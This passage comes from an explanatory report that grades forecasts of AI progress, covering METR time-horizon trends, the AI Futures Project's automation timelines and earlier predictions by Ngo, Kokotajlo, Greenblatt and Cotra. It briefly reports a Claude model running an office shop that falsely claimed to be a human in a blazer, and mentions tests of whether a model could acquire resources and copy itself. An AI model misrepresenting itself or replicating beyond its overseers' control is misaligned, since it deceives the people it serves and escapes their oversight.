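where *v* determines how quickly greater capability turns into more automation. Human researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do. At 50% automation, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and at 99% it gets a hundred times as much. This speeds up software progress, although the model also makes improvements harder to find over time and lets a shortage of computing power hold research back.

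In the middle of Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute has to grow about 17-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%, and about 500,000-fold to raise it from 50% to 99%. He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, going from 50% to 99% would take about five years. It would take less than three years at the fast end of his range and more than seven at the slow end.

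The full simulation gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. Kwa was deliberately cautious in assuming that AI never automates quite all of the work and that its capability doesn't grow superexponentially. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

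His model also depends on uncertain numbers, especially *v*, but *v* concerns something people can observe more directly. They can ask researchers how much work AI is doing for them, or run trials with and without AI, whereas nobody can watch a programmer complete a 1,200-year task.

### The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project kept using the horizon for longer. In April 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of that shift came from cutting the required horizon from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, that change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

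By August, the group was looking for a better method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted that disagreement about superexponential growth could produce vastly different predictions.

Their favourite replacement is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An AI that is no help has an uplift of 1, not 0, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5, and one doubling would make them twice as fast and a second three times as fast. They extend this trend until it reaches the uplift they expect from an automated coder. They also tried a similar method with AI companies' revenue.

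The forecasts changed much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They define this as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

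They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That milestone is much closer to what people usually mean by AGI than any level of programming ability.

Lifland and colleagues reached similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
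| Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose and learn from experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

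The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly concern the same recent acceleration and several rely on information from one company. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

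The earliest date is also the least robust. Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. This was very unlikely under the model, so the runs they kept were those in which automation was unusually powerful. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, they kept the wrong runs. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the predicted dates later, because it ruled out many of the runs in which AI was accelerating fastest.

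Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's assessment, that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She had not seen the redacted evidence.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found strong evidence that AI can soon do all the research, but only moderate evidence that the research speed-up will compound. A shortage of chips could limit compounding, because AI researchers need computing power to run experiments and a company can increase its supply of AI labour much faster than its supply of chips. In Davidson's view, a twofold speed-up without a serious bottleneck rules out the most pessimistic claims about this problem, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck later, when there are many more AI researchers for each chip.

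## How the early forecasts turned out

Richard Ngo made his first dated predictions in March 2023, two years before METR published a chart that anyone could extend. Many later forecasts predicted points on that chart, but Ngo described in ordinary words what AI would be able to do, and most of his predictions turned out to be very hard to grade.

### Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025

Ngo listed ten things he thought neural networks would more likely than not do by the end of 2025, and soon reprinted the list in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He called the predictions mostly intuitions, informed by his t-AGI scale. He estimated that most would take about two years, until spring 2025, but added nine months because other people would apply different standards.

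| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Have human-level situational awareness | Not decidable |
| Beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world | Not decidable |
| Do better than most peer reviewers | Not decidable |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Met for simple apps |
| Beat any human on any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes | Missed |
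| Write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Not decidable |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | Probably missed |
| Pass the 2023 tests of autonomous replication | Not decidable |
| Have romantic or sexual interactions with 5% of American adults, and strong emotional attachment from 1% | Not decidable |
| Cooperate on complex tasks without training for it | Not decidable |

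Ngo claimed only that each prediction was "more likely than not" to come true. If he gave each one a 55% chance, he expected five or six of the ten to come true, so two misses don't count against him. But it is hard to learn much about his judgment from the list, because seven of the predictions have no clear verdict.

The clearest miss was the forecast about ten-minute office tasks. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, the market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved NO on 17 January 2026. The market's owner had invited users to propose tasks that AI still couldn't do. Arranging a meeting by email would count, but pretending to be in the office on a video call wouldn't. One user described adding an auto-save to the column filters in a company's software. This took someone who knew the code five or ten minutes,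 and the owner agreed that it would count.

Ngo had set an extremely high bar, because the AI has to beat every human at each task, and a single counterexample would refute a claim about "any computer task". A trader in Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, an earlier market on the same prediction, pointed out that beating every human is sometimes impossible. If the task is to type your best guess of where the US president is, an AI can't beat someone standing next to the president. Traders on Manifold also argued over the word "typical", because a typical worker can hardly add up a column in Excel. One replied that the word only limits which tasks count, but the AI still has to beat the world's best Excel users at those tasks.

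The prediction would probably have failed under a looser standard too. In METR's 2025 study, horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and the longest software horizon at the end of that year was a little over five hours. If that gap still applied, the best agents would have failed more than half of ten-minute computer-use tasks.

The prediction about whole apps is the most likely to have come true. Cotra gives writing a simple browser game as an example of an eight-hour task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon, so it should have managed such a game a bit less than half the time, and Ngo didn't say how often an AI had to succeed. It is less clear that an AI could "distribute" an app, because publishing one usually requires an account in somebody's name. The verdict in the table assumes that a person may supply the account.

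Ngo first wrote that the films would be 20 minutes long, then cut this to five, and kept changing his mind after seeing new AI videos. He also didn't say how much a person could help. In 2025 someone could make a five-minute film by generating hundreds of clips and editing them together, but making a whole film from one instruction is much harder. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a coherent four-minute video with at least two characters. By August, the best examples she had found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. If nobody could clearly do this in August 2026, it is unlikely that anybody could at the end of 2025.

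### Predictions nobody could settle

The peer review market ran into trouble despite its careful procedure. The plan in Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* was to ask Ngo in January 2026 how AI compared with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. He would judge separately whether readers preferred the AI's reviews and whether the AI was better at spotting important errors. If the answers differed, the market would resolve to 50%. Traders put the chance at 73% at one point, partly because the standard of human reviewing is so low. The market's owner glanced through reviews of rejected papers from 2024 and thought more than a tenth of the reviews could have been written by someone who had read only one page.

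One trader objected that most of the value of peer review comes from catching hidden flaws in a few papers. A reviewer who missed them could still be right about most papers, just as an airport scanner that always reported "no bomb" would almost always be right but useless. The owner replied that Ngo had written "better than most peer reviewers", which is a claim about ordinary reviews of ordinary papers. That is the more natural reading, but the trader's test is closer to what a conference would want to know before replacing its reviewers. An AI could easily pass one test and fail the other, and asking Ngo would only tell us which one he meant.

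The evidence on fiction is thin. *‘fiction by AI’ tag*, an index of writing about AI fiction, lists a 2026 article by Russell, "AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", about a winner of the 2025 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. If an AI did write that story, the first half of the prediction came true, but it is hard to prove such an accusation or to establish how much a person edited the text. *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025) describes how a novelist used AI to produce a book of roughly 50,000 words in March 2025. He had usually said no, or laughed, when people asked whether an AI could write a novel, but after the experiment his answer was "a meandering yes". Whether the book was publishable depends on the publisher, and anyone can publish a book online.

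Ngo's prediction about plans was controversial from the start, so he clarified that he meant AI would write better plans than any one person could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. To check this, somebody would have to carry out both sets of plans in similar companies and wait for the results. Ngo also thought the best plans are often just "try X, see what happens, iterate", which leaves little on paper to compare.

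For an AI, situational awareness in his sense includes understanding that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. AI models could describe both in 2025. But that year, a Claude model running a shop in Anthropic's office claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and there is no agreed limit on how many such errors a "human-level" system may make.

The replication tests should have been the easiest item to grade, because Ngo named a fixed version, the one described in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which tested whether a model could acquire resources and set up copies of itself. But the team that ran those tests, which later became METR, moved on to other tasks, and passing a newer test doesn't show that a model would pass the old one.

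The attachment prediction concerned what people would report, so a survey could in principle settle it. But the result would depend on how the question was worded, because a week of flirting with a chatbot could count as one interaction or many.

Teams of agents were certainly cooperating by August 2026, when they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but that was after the deadline. Companies also rarely disclose whether they trained a model to work with others, so outsiders can't tell whether the cooperation was emergent.

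### What people would still do better

Ngo also predicted that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still do four things better than AI, though much more slowly: write novels, robustly pursue a plan over several days, make scientific breakthroughs (including new theorems), and do typical manual labour. He appears to have been right about all four. Even the best agents had a 50% horizon of about five hours, so they were far from being able to pursue a plan robustly over several days.

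The forecast about new theorems was the first to fail. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and formal proof checkers had verified them. Cotra had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of 2026. In August she judged that AI had beaten this prediction in spirit, although some people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the paper. AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis followed later in the year.

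Ngo had allowed for one exception in 2025, expecting neural networks to have proved at least one new theorem. Traders in Manifold's *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* gave this a 38% chance at one point, but disagreed about what would count. Some thought it had already happened, citing a faster sorting routine that an AI had found in 2023, which others found unimpressive. One trader bet heavily on NO and then decided that was a mistake, because a minor new theorem is far easier to produce than a breakthrough.

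Plans lasting several days are the exception AI is most likely to overcome next. But even if GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of a working week, as the report cited by Faisal suggests, it still fails half the tasks of that length, which is not robust. Novels and manual labour look further off. Kokotajlo replied to Ngo in 2023 that AI would be able to do everything on the list of exceptions by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour, which might take another year or two.

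### How fast t would grow

Kokotajlo also asked Ngo how long it would be before AI could work towards goals over several days as coherently as a typical professional. Ngo gave what he called a "very haphazard" answer. He took the systems of 2023 to be 1-second AGIs, guessed that t would rise tenfold every year and a half, and counted a day as 10,000 seconds. Going from one second to a day would then take four tenfold steps, or six years, so he expected coherence over several days in six to seven years, in 2029 or 2030.

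If a day is instead counted as exactly eight hours, a 1-second AGI would become a 1-day AGI after 6.7 years, in early 2030, and a 3-day AGI late that year. The rounding matters much less than the growth rate, which Ngo said a more careful study could persuade him to halve or double. With 10,000 seconds as the target, doubling the rate gives 2026 and halving it gives 2035.

His answer also conflicts with his post, where he wrote that AI was close to the 1-minute level and a couple of years from the 1-hour level. That would mean 1-hour AGI in about 2025, but the rate in his comment gives 2028.

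Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. He thought that AIs good at all 2,000-second tasks would quickly generalise to much longer ones, and that they would also speed up AI research. The table compares the two paths with METR's measurements:

| | Ngo | Kokotajlo | METR's 50% horizon on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | – | 3.5 minutes |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds | 5 hours 20 minutes |
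| 2026 | about 100 seconds | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) | about 45 hours |

The columns measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that both men were far too cautious. Ngo's t covers most cognitive tasks, and Kokotajlo said his numbers covered "pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks" of that length or less. METR's horizon requires success on only half of the tasks in one of AI's best fields. The columns already differ by a factor of about 200 in 2023, when Ngo was describing existing systems rather than forecasting.

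The growth rates are easier to compare. Ngo's haphazard guess was tenfold growth every 18 months, or a doubling every 5.4 months. METR's horizon grew about 91-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or tenfold every 16 or 17 months. The guess was therefore close, at least for software. Some of the match is luck, because GPT-4's horizon falls just where the easy stretch that Fithian found on METR's scale begins.

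In the following year the horizon grew about eightfold, compared with 4.6-fold at Ngo's rate and 20-fold on Kokotajlo's path. METR added new tasks during that year, so the eightfold figure is rough. Kokotajlo appears to have been right to expect an acceleration but to have overestimated it.

Kokotajlo's 2,000-second prediction for 2026 can't be graded directly, because no one has tested AI on pretty much all half-hour intellectual tasks. In METR's November update, reported by Newsroom America, models were weak at scoring philosophical arguments, which is some evidence against the prediction. Kokotajlo also expected AIs at this level to be automating "huge portions" of AI research. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which is close to what he described. The automation he predicted seems to have arrived before the general ability he thought would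 cause it.

### METR's own extrapolation

In March 2025, METR wrote that if the trend of the previous six years continued to the end of the decade, AI could carry out month-long projects by itself. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon and doubling every seven months, software horizons would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about mid-2029. They would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, but the trend that Kinniment and colleagues published that month was already at roughly 45 hours.

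METR's forecast looks too slow, though its deadline is still years away. It assumed that the trend would continue at the same rate, and the trend has since sped up. Critics at the time mostly expected the forecast to prove too fast. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who justified short timelines by extending straight lines on graphs. In 2026 its writer added a note at the top that said "It looks like I was wrong!"

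### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included enough numerical predictions for the group to grade it later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each result into a pace relative to the scenario, so progress that took 12 months instead of the predicted six would have a pace of 0.5. The group estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but the group trusts that figure less because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

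The accuracy of the forecasts varied a lot between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the rise was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, while the scenario had predicted this for June.

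AI Futures Project gives its time-horizon forecast two grades. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The second figure is a fairer grade of the forecast people saw. The group chose the central trajectory from many simulated ones because it produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario did, and that choice could have made the comparison more favorable.

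The published curve predicted much longer horizons than models achieved. When tdo relayed GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter noted that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of only about 70 minutes. On an accelerating curve, a moderate error in the pace can put the forecast horizon off by a factor of three or four.

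For the end of 2026, the same central trajectory predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. On METR's trend, the 50% horizon should be about 58 hours by then. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, it will be around 12 hours, a tenth of the prediction. At the current pace, it would take another year to reach 120 hours.

But AI's effect on research is much closer to schedule. In the scenario, AI speeds up the software side of AI research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the group estimated that AI was speeding up progress there 1.7-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration is too wide to tell whether the scenario is early or late on this measure. Still, AI has nearly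 reached the predicted speed-up with horizons a tenth as long as predicted, so it may need a much shorter horizon to accelerate research than the group assumed in 2025.

### Greenblatt and Cotra

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would drive very fast progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that this could have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fast scenario was too high by a factor of 3.5. Greenblatt had taken that scenario seriously, but it was not his central forecast.

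He concluded that progress was a little faster than the historical rate and would stay fairly steady. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but he suspected most of the improvement came from a single jump, the release of OpenAI's o3. For the next two years he expected a doubling time of about 170 days, which would bring horizons to two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

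The next six months did not match his forecast. Opus 4.6 passed an eight-hour horizon in February 2026, half a year later than in his fast scenario. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours starting from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, but the trend was at 45 hours. If it continues, horizons will reach two weeks in about February 2027, nearly a year before he expected.

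Greenblatt had put the chance of an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028 at only perhaps 25%, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt also expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast failed even sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. If horizons kept doubling slightly less than twice a year, as they had since 2019, the longest would be a bit under 20 hours. She raised her estimate to 24 because the recent pace might be faster.

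Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. In March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The results on individual tasks persuaded her more than the uncertain 12-hour estimate did. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

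In March, Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could measure horizons that long. The January median was clearly too low. The March guess is probably too high, because a trend line at 45 hours in late November should reach only about 58 by New Year, although a new model could still beat the trend.

### Errors in both directions

The forecasts in hours can go into one table, because METR's scale lets readers see how far each one was too high or too low. The measured figures for the end of 2026 assume that the trend continues through the last few weeks of the year.

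| Forecast | When made | Forecast horizon | Measured or on trend | Forecast ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, for November 2026 | March 2025 | 8 h | 45 h | 0.2 |
| *AI 2027*'s published curve, for the end of 2025 (80% success) | April 2025 | 4 h | at most about 70 min | at least 3.4 |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario, for August 2025 | Before August 2025 | 8 h | 2 h 17 min | 3.5 |
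| Greenblatt's steady pace, for November 2026 | August 2025 | 16–24 h | 45 h | 0.4–0.5 |
| Cotra's median, for the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 h | 58 h | 0.4 |
| Cotra's revised guess, for the end of 2026 | March 2026 | over 100 h | 58 h | over 1.7 |

The forecasts erred in both directions, and forecasters seem to have put too much weight on the latest news. The two high forecasts for 2025 came after a run of fast progress in 2024. GPT-5 then disappointed people, and Greenblatt's next forecast was too low. Opus 4.6 did better than expected, and Cotra's next guess was probably too high. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only six forecasts, made by a few people who read one another's work.

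Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* (2026) graded a collection of forecasts about 2025 that were made in words, and found that most overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make bold predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. She underestimated AI in her own forecast, which wrongly predicted that it would still fail a word puzzle or an easy variant of it.

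A survey is less prone to that bias, since everyone answers the same questions. Epoch AI helped analyse one that asked for forecasts about 2025. The respondents, who followed the field closely, expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

People can still dispute whether a forecast in hours came true if it doesn't state a success rate. Julian Schrittwieser's prediction in Taylor's collection was that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. In February, Opus 4.6 exceeded that length by several hours at a 50% success rate, but reached only 70 minutes at 80%.

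METR's figures are also uncertain. A systematic error of the size ErnestScribbler considered could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is larger than some of the misses in the table. Such an error matters less for grading than its size suggests, because Cotra was forecasting the number METR would publish. If METR's hours are all too long by the same factor, the horizon she started from was inflated as well.

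### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, and that month it declared the goal met. The date is precise, but the word "intern" doesn't specify a task length or a success rate.

The company estimated in October that its agents finished a little under half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and about a third of four-to-eight-hour ones.

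Interns work under supervision, so an agent can need help and still count as one. The claim is reasonable if an intern is an assistant who can take on a morning's work and often needs correcting. It is not if an intern is someone who can be left alone for a day with a good chance of success, because the agents failed most of the longer tasks. A fair test would give the same tasks to actual interns and compare the success rates. Without that comparison, whether OpenAI met its goal depends on who is judging, as with Ngo's predictions about plans and peer review.
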